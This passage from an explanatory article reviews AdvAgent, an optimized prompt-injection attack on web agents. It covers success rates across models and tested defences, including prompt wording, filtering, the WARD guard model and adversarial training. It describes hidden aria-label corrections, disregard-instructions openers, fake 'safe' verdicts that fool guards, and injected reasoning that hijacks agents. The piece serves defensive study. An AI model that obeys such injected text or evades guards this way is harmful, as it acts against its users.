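The ranking is the same in every column, which supports the claim that AdvAgent beats these rivals. However, its success is no longer nearly certain. On GPT-4o, AdvAgent worked at least once in 10 attempts on 43.6% of tasks, so its average success rate per attempt must be between 4.4% and 43.6%.

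Newer models probably account for part of the fall. InjecAgent's rate also dropped by more than half between GPT-4V and GPT-4o, and a faulty copy of AdvAgent couldn't have caused that. The Gemini results are harder to explain this way, because InjecAgent's rate fell by only about a quarter between the two Gemini versions, while AdvAgent's fell by almost two-thirds. Either Gemini 2.5 Flash had become much better at resisting texts tuned to it, or the rerun didn't reproduce the tuning as well as the original. Zhang and colleagues also had less reason than AdvAgent's inventors to maximize its success rate, because they were comparing it with their own system, which reached 53.0%, 44.9% and 24.0% on the three models.

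Xu and colleagues also ran AdvAgent against a second web agent, WebExperT, where it succeeded in 36.6% of attacks with GPT-4o, 29.3% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 15.6% with GPT-5. These rates are 4 to 7 percentage points below those for SeeAct, so the weakness isn't peculiar to that agent.

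## The defences tested and the resistance of newer agents

The success rates so far are for agents with no added protection. Xu and colleagues also tested three defences for SeeAct, each of which changes only the wording of the prompt. They took the ideas from Learn Prompting, an online guide to writing prompts, and tried them with Gemini 1.5 Flash but not GPT-4V.

### Markers and warnings in the prompt

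Random sequence enclosure puts a string of random characters before and after the user's request to help the model tell it apart from other text. The instruction defence warns the model that attackers may try to mislead it. The sandwich defence places the request between two similar prompts to keep the model focused on it. The table gives AdvAgent's success rates in percent.

| Defense | Finance | Medical | Housing | Cooking | Average |
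|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Random sequence enclosure | 61.6 | 97.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 89.8 |
| Instruction defense | 57.2 | 98.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 88.8 |
| Sandwich defense | 65.6 | 93.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 89.8 |

The defences lowered the average attack success rate by only 10 or 11 percentage points, and finance sites accounted for 84% to 95% of each drop. The defences stopped more than a third of the attacks on finance sites but none on housing and cooking sites.

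Xu and colleagues don't explain the difference, but two of their printed examples suggest a possible reason. The hidden text on the finance site begins with a command to disregard other instructions, while the text on the medical site begins with an apology for a misunderstanding. A warning about attackers should work better against the command than the apology. But these are single examples, and the finance attacks also weakened most when the researchers moved the text or switched models, so they may just have been more fragile.

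Prompt wording alone may fail against apologetic injected text because the text poses as the user's own correction. Random characters can mark the original request, but users who change their minds also leave their original request in place. If the model treats the switch from Microsoft to NVIDIA as the user's decision, neither marking the Microsoft request more clearly nor adding a second reminder to follow the user contradicts it. The warning helps only if the model identifies the correction as an attack, and a polite request to type another company's name doesn't look much like one.

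A stricter prompt could state that the user never writes inside web pages, so any correction found there must be false. Xu and colleagues don't print their warning, so it is unclear how close it came to this. They also don't report retraining the adversarial prompter against the protected agent. An attacker who did so might regain much of the success rate lost to the defences on finance sites.

*WARD* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports similarly poor results for protective wording against different attacks, which appeared in pop-ups, messages and emails. Adding such wording to the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, lowered the attacks' success rate from 33.7% to 33.0% for an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and from 77.0% to 75.0% for one running on Gemini 2.0 Pro.

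### Removing the hidden text

Xu and colleagues did not test any defence that filters the page, looks for attacks or retrains the agent's model. The simplest of these would delete every attribute in the page's code that browsers don't display, so AdvAgent's text would never reach the model.

The drawback is that agents need some of these attributes. A search button may show only a picture of a magnifying glass, and its aria-label may be its only name. Many agents also read the accessibility tree, a simplified description of the page that browsers prepare for screen readers, and the tree takes names from the same labels. Without these labels, an agent would have to work out from the screenshot what each unnamed button does.

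Removing aria-label alone wouldn't be enough, since AdvAgent's texts worked almost as well in the id attribute. But agents can do without the site's own ids, because the software around the model can number the elements itself. That software could also drop a label whenever the element already has visible text. The box in the share example shows "Type an investment name or symbol", so the agent would lose little there. For buttons with only a picture, the software could keep short labels and cut long ones, although an attacker might then train a model to write shorter texts. None of the papers discussed here measures how many tasks an agent would fail with such a filter.

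Even a filter that removed all hidden content would leave the visible text, where attackers can also put instructions. The attack would then no longer be stealthy, because the site's staff and visitors could read them.

### A second model that checks the page

A developer can also have another model look for attacks instead of removing text. WARD, which Cao and colleagues published in May 2026, is a guard model that runs alongside a web agent. It receives the user's request, the page's text and a screenshot. It writes a short explanation, labels the page malicious or benign, and identifies the attacker's apparent goal and the location of the injected text. The smaller of its two versions has 0.8 billion parameters and takes about 2.2 seconds per page. The agents in the tests took longer than that to choose an action, so it doesn't slow them down.

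Cao and colleagues trained the guard on about 177,600 examples from real websites and imitations of services such as email. They put attacks in the HTML, the screenshot or both. About half of the examples were harmless, but many of these contained notices or messages of the same kinds as the attacks. The researchers added these to stop the guard from flagging every page that contains instructions.

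The guard also reads what the attacker writes, so the attacker can try to fool it. The researchers tested this with pages from EIA, the earlier attack on SeeAct, by adding a fake verdict to the HTML that the page was safe. An early version of the smaller guard caught only 35.2% of these pages. After the researchers trained it on 10,500 attacks that included such verdicts, it caught them all. In the last stage, another model rewrote attacks until they got past the guard, and the researchers trained the guard on the successful ones. This lowered the attacker's success rate against the smaller guard from 28.8% to 5.6% of cases, with up to 10 tries per case.

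The test closest to AdvAgent's attack used 1,414 EIA pages with injections only in the HTML, and WARD detected all of them. It also wrongly flagged only 0.26% of the 7,605 steps that an agent running on GPT-4o took in ordinary web tasks. But GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 also detected every EIA page when used as guards, so these pages aren't a very demanding test.

Cao and colleagues cite AdvWeb but did not test WARD on it. Before the guard reads a page, a program extracts the text and keeps the names of HTML tags. The paper doesn't mention attributes. If the program drops them, the guard would miss a hidden aria-label that the agent can still read. This should be easy to fix, but the guard has to receive everything the agent receives.

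If WARD did receive the label, it would have a good chance of catching it, because the user's request names Microsoft and the label tells the agent to type NVIDIA. The attacks WARD misses use subtler text. In one, a user asked for ten used bikes in Berlin, and the attacker added a "Smart Search" box with ten invented listings. WARD labeled the page benign because the box contained no suspicious instructions and looked like a normal feature of the site. Cao and colleagues note that a stricter guard would probably flag more real features like this. An attacker trained against both the agent and the guard might learn to write hidden text that reads like ordinary page information.

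### Training agents against automated attackers

Developers can also train the agent's own model to ignore injections, using attackers that work somewhat like AdvAgent. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes this approach for the agent in its Atlas browser. The company trained a language model to write injections, using reinforcement learning. This attacker can test an injection in a simulator before settling on it, and it receives the agent's full reasoning and actions in response, whereas AdvAgent receives only whether each text worked. OpenAI doesn't show outsiders the agent's full reasoning, so it hopes to find attacks before they do.

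In one attack this system found, a user asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply. The agent comes across a malicious email and sends the user's resignation to the CEO instead. OpenAI trained the agent on attacks that still worked and gave the new version to all Atlas users, but it published no success rates. It expects prompt injection will probably never be fully "solved".

OpenAI also designs its agents to ask for confirmation before some important actions, such as purchases, and advises users to check the details. This could stop the attack in AdvAgent's share example if the confirmation request shows the company's name and the user reads it.

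*GPT-Red*, from July 2026, reports a much larger effort. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 as an attacker while also training a group of defending models. The attacker earned a reward when its injection worked, and the defenders earned one for resisting it and finishing the user's task, since an agent that refused to do anything would be safe but useless. The training used roughly as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's recent GPT-5 models.

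The attacker could change only one tool response or a few unprotected files. In the browsing tasks, it could rewrite the text of one website. In other tasks, it changed a limited part of a page, such as an ad, and the defender saw the result as a screenshot. AdvAgent's hidden text would have no effect on an agent that sees only screenshots.

One of the attacker's best tricks, which resembles AdvAgent's fake corrections, is to write text that looks like the agent's own reasoning. The agent then continues as if the attacker's plan were its own. In a test where these attacks appeared in chat messages, GPT-5.1 resisted only 5.2% of them. GPT-5.6, which OpenAI trained on GPT-Red's attacks, resisted 95.9%.

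GPT-5.6 also did well in other tests, though its results varied with the attacks used. When GPT-Red wrote new injections for tasks from a 2025 public competition, under 4% of its attempts worked. GPT-5.6 also resisted every human-written attack from that competition. For a harder set of tests, OpenAI kept the more successful half of GPT-Red's attacks, as well as whole types of task, out of training. GPT-5.6 resisted between about 50% and 89% of the attacks in those tests. So the training carries over to unfamiliar attacks, but an attacker who finds the strongest ones can still succeed fairly often. OpenAI ran the competition tasks without the other safeguards its products have, so real attackers would probably succeed less often.

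This kind of training could address the weakness that prompt wording doesn't fix. OpenAI teaches its models to rank instructions by source, with the user above web pages and other tool output. A model that follows this ranking should ignore a correction inside a page, even if it sounds exactly like the user. But this works only if the agent's developer passes the page to the model as tool output. If the software pastes page code into the same message as the user's request, the model has no reliable way to separate the two.

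### How newer models do in tests

Saban (2026), in *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, tested models that had already had this general kind of training. Saban wrote 56 attacks by hand and used eight simulated websites, including a bank and a shop. Some attacks used pop-ups or banners, while others used hidden text, including text in aria-label. In 140 runs of multi-step tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 never did what the attacker wanted. Saban calculates that the true success rate for such attacks is probably below 2.6%. The 140 runs appear to include four with no attack, but leaving them out would barely change this limit.

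The count also excludes a banking task because its correct answer changed during the experiment. With that task included, 2 of 158 runs failed. In both, the agent stopped early after reading a notice that its work was already done.

Saban also varied the system prompt in 24 runs with Sonnet 4.6. The model resisted every attack, even when the prompt told it to follow any instructions on the page, so its resistance must come from training, not protective wording. In another 16 runs, on the older Claude Sonnet 4, some attacks had a goal close to AdvAgent's, which is to change a single value. One changed the account behind a menu option without changing the name on screen, but the agent still sent every transfer to the right account.

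These results are weaker evidence about attackers who optimize their texts. Saban's handwritten versions only approximate published attacks, and Saban cites AdvAgent but didn't rerun it. The one automated test added random strings to the handwritten texts and improved them by trial and error, with at most five tries per case. None of its 100 attempts worked. The simple search came from AutoInject's code, but the test didn't use AutoInject's trained attacker. Saban thinks optimized wording explains most of the gap between these zero success rates and the high rates in earlier papers. That fits AdvAgent, where changing one word could decide the result, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of wording from the effect of newer models.

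The same two models were much easier to attack as coding agents. Saban put malicious steps in skill files, the instructions a coding agent loads before it starts work. The best of these attacks succeeded in all 40 runs with Sonnet 4.6 and in 79 of 100 with GPT-5.4. Skill files are harder to defend against than web pages because the user wants the agent to follow them, so the agent can't just ignore their instructions as it can ignore a label on a text box. The result is therefore weak evidence that AdvAgent would work on these models, but it shows that an agent that resists attacks in a browser can still be vulnerable elsewhere.

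Resistance within the browser also varied by type of attack. When Saban ran another benchmark's attacks on the two models, an agent started on the attacker's goal in 1 of 30 runs with pop-ups and 5 of 20 with emails and chat messages.

In Anthropic's own browser test, the attacker's success rate fell from 49.36% against Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 1.29% against Sonnet 4.6, according to Saban. These figures are the share of scenarios in which the attacker succeeded when allowed many attempts at each. Anthropic had earlier measured the share of individual attacks that succeeded, which was 13.8% for Sonnet 4.5. Improved safeguards around the same model cut that to 1.9%.

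The number of attempts matters just as much. VentureBeat reported that a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, worked 17.8% of the time when the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards. Within 200 attempts, attackers succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. An attacker who can edit a busy page gets many attempts, though someone may notice the failures.

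Later results for web browsing are better. In Anthropic's May 2026 test of Claude Opus 4.8 in 129 browser environments, attackers hijacked the agent about 31% of the time before safeguards, according to VentureBeat. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a rate of 0% across 129 scenarios for Claude Opus 5, released in July. The improvement comes from the model itself only if the 0% also excludes safeguards. In a more general injection test by the security firm Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts fell less, from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. Anthropic says Opus 5's largest agent-safety improvement over Opus 4.8 was in resistance to prompt injection.

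These figures are hard to compare with those of other companies. VentureBeat found that OpenAI's April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 reported tests only of injections through connectors, which link the model to services such as email. Google had published no injection results for its Gemini 3 models.

None of these tests used AdvAgent's adversarial prompter. The newest model with a published AdvAgent result appears to be GPT-5, which Genesis tested in October 2025. Attack texts tuned to one model mostly fail on another, so a fair test on a current model would require collecting new successful attacks and retraining the prompter.

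That could be difficult against a model that resists almost everything. If 1% of GPT-4's candidate texts worked, 2,400 trials would produce about 24 successes to learn from, but if none worked, training couldn't begin. A score of zero would then show only that this method had failed, and an attacker that learns from near misses might still succeed.
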